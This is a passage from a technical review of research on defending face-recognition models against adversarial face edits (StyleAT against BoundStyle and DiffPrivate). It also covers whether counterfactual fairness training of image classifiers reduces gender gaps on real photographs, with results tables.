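| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8 | 42.6 | 47.2 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 18.1 |

On LFW, StyleAT clearly helps against BoundStyle. The gain at a budget of 2 is about 29 pairs out of 216, well beyond what chance would explain. On VGG-Face, the gain at a budget of 3 is one pair out of 156, and the confidence intervals overlap at every budget, although the estimates consistently favour StyleAT. A second network, RepVGG, showed a similar pattern. At a budget of 3, its score rose from 40.5 to 54.3 per cent on LFW but only from 32.0 to 35.7 per cent on VGG-Face.

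The smaller budgets matter more in practice, because at a budget of 3 most people no longer recognised the attacked faces either. At a budget of 1, where most viewers still saw the same person, StyleAT reduced missed matches from 14 to 5 on LFW and from 25 to 18 on VGG-Face. These improvements are useful, but they are based on very few faces.

StyleAT never trains on DiffPrivate, yet it raises accuracy on LFW by 12 to 15 points at DiffPrivate's three largest budgets. Much of this gain comes from the pixel loss, which trains the model to resist noise. Without that loss, training on BoundStyle's edits gives about half of the gain at a budget of 4 and about a third at the other two. DOA, which uses no edited faces, does nearly as well as StyleAT against DiffPrivate in several tests, but it usually makes the model more vulnerable to BoundStyle.

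The paper's headline gains, of up to 28.6 points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate, are larger than any in the tests where the attacker knows the defence. Defended models do much better when the attack targets the original model. For example, when DiffPrivate altered LFW faces at a budget of 6 to fool undefended RepVGG, RepVGG with StyleAT recognised 88.9 per cent of them. It recognised only 50.0 per cent when the attack targeted the defended model.

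All of these tests measure missed matches. Shapira and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of pairs of unedited photos of different people match, but they didn't test whether an attacker could edit one person's face to match another's. Training a model to overlook differences between faces could make such false matches easier, though the triplet loss should counteract this because it also trains the model to separate each person from a stranger.

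### What happens on real photographs?

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*. They trained classifiers on faces with edited gender features, then compared errors on real photographs of men and women. One classifier predicts blond hair on CelebA and another predicts smiling on LFW. They edited features such as facial hair, jawline and skin texture with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion editor that follows written instructions.

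Five annotators checked whether each edit to the test images had changed the right features and preserved the rest. They kept 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs. A second group confirmed that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had nearly always stayed the same. The editor tended to remove makeup along with feminine features, so Jung and colleagues allowed makeup to change.

They report the flip rate on the edited faces and a group gap on real ones. To get the group gap, they compare the classifier's accuracy on men and women whose photographs have the same correct answer. They do this for each answer and take the larger difference. If the classifier recognised blond hair on 85 per cent of blond women and 38 per cent of blond men, the gap would be at least 47 points.

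| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA group gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| With edited faces added | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Reweighting, no edited faces | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 90.87 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
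| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

Adding edited faces to the training data more than halved the flip rate on CelebA, but the gap on real photographs fell by only 2.4 points. On LFW, the flip rate fell by a third and the gap grew slightly. Counterfactual pairing penalises differences between the classifier's internal representations of a face and its edited version. It lowered the flip rate further but widened the gap on both datasets, so a developer who tested only on edited faces would have chosen it without seeing that the gap had grown.

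Jung and colleagues blame hair length, which correlates with gender in these photographs but which the edits are meant to leave unchanged. Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair on 90 per cent of long-haired blond people and 40 per cent of short-haired ones, and uses no other gender-related feature, so editing a beard or jaw never changes its output. If 90 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have long hair, it recognises blond hair on 85 per cent of blond women and 45 per cent of blond men.

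To test this explanation, they edited the hair length of CelebA faces. The ordinary classifier changed its answer on 15.27 per cent of them, and the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing changed its answer on 20.37 per cent. Training the classifier to ignore some gender-related features seems to have made it rely more on another, hair length. A sensitivity map built from CelebA's labels, which don't include hair length, might not show this.

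The paper's own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses the ordinary classifier as a teacher. The new classifier is trained to match the average of the teacher's representations of the original and edited face. If the teacher gives 2.0 for one and 1.0 for the other, the target for both is 1.5. This removes the difference caused by the edit while keeping the new classifier close to a teacher that relies less on hair length. The flip rate for hair-length edits fell to 10.85 per cent and the group gap fell to 13.23 points, but accuracy also dropped by about 2.5 points.

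Reweighting, which needs no editor, gives more weight to photographs with rare combinations of label and gender, and it roughly halved the CelebA gap. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Jung and colleagues chose its settings to reduce the gap but chose the settings for the methods using edited faces to reduce the flip rate. Poor edits may also have made those methods less effective, since nobody checked the training images, and annotators had rejected about two thirds of the test edits made with the same instructions. But distillation used the same unchecked images and did better than reweighting on both measures, so how a developer uses edited faces also matters.

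As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar test for lipstick, eyeglasses or beards. CelebA's labels would make it easy to sort the test photographs for SIA's eyeglasses classifier by whether the person wears lipstick, but that classifier made only about 37 errors on 10,000 unedited photographs before any retraining. Those errors would be too few to show a modest improvement once they were split between the two groups. A convincing test would need harder photographs, with enough people in every combination of glasses and lipstick.
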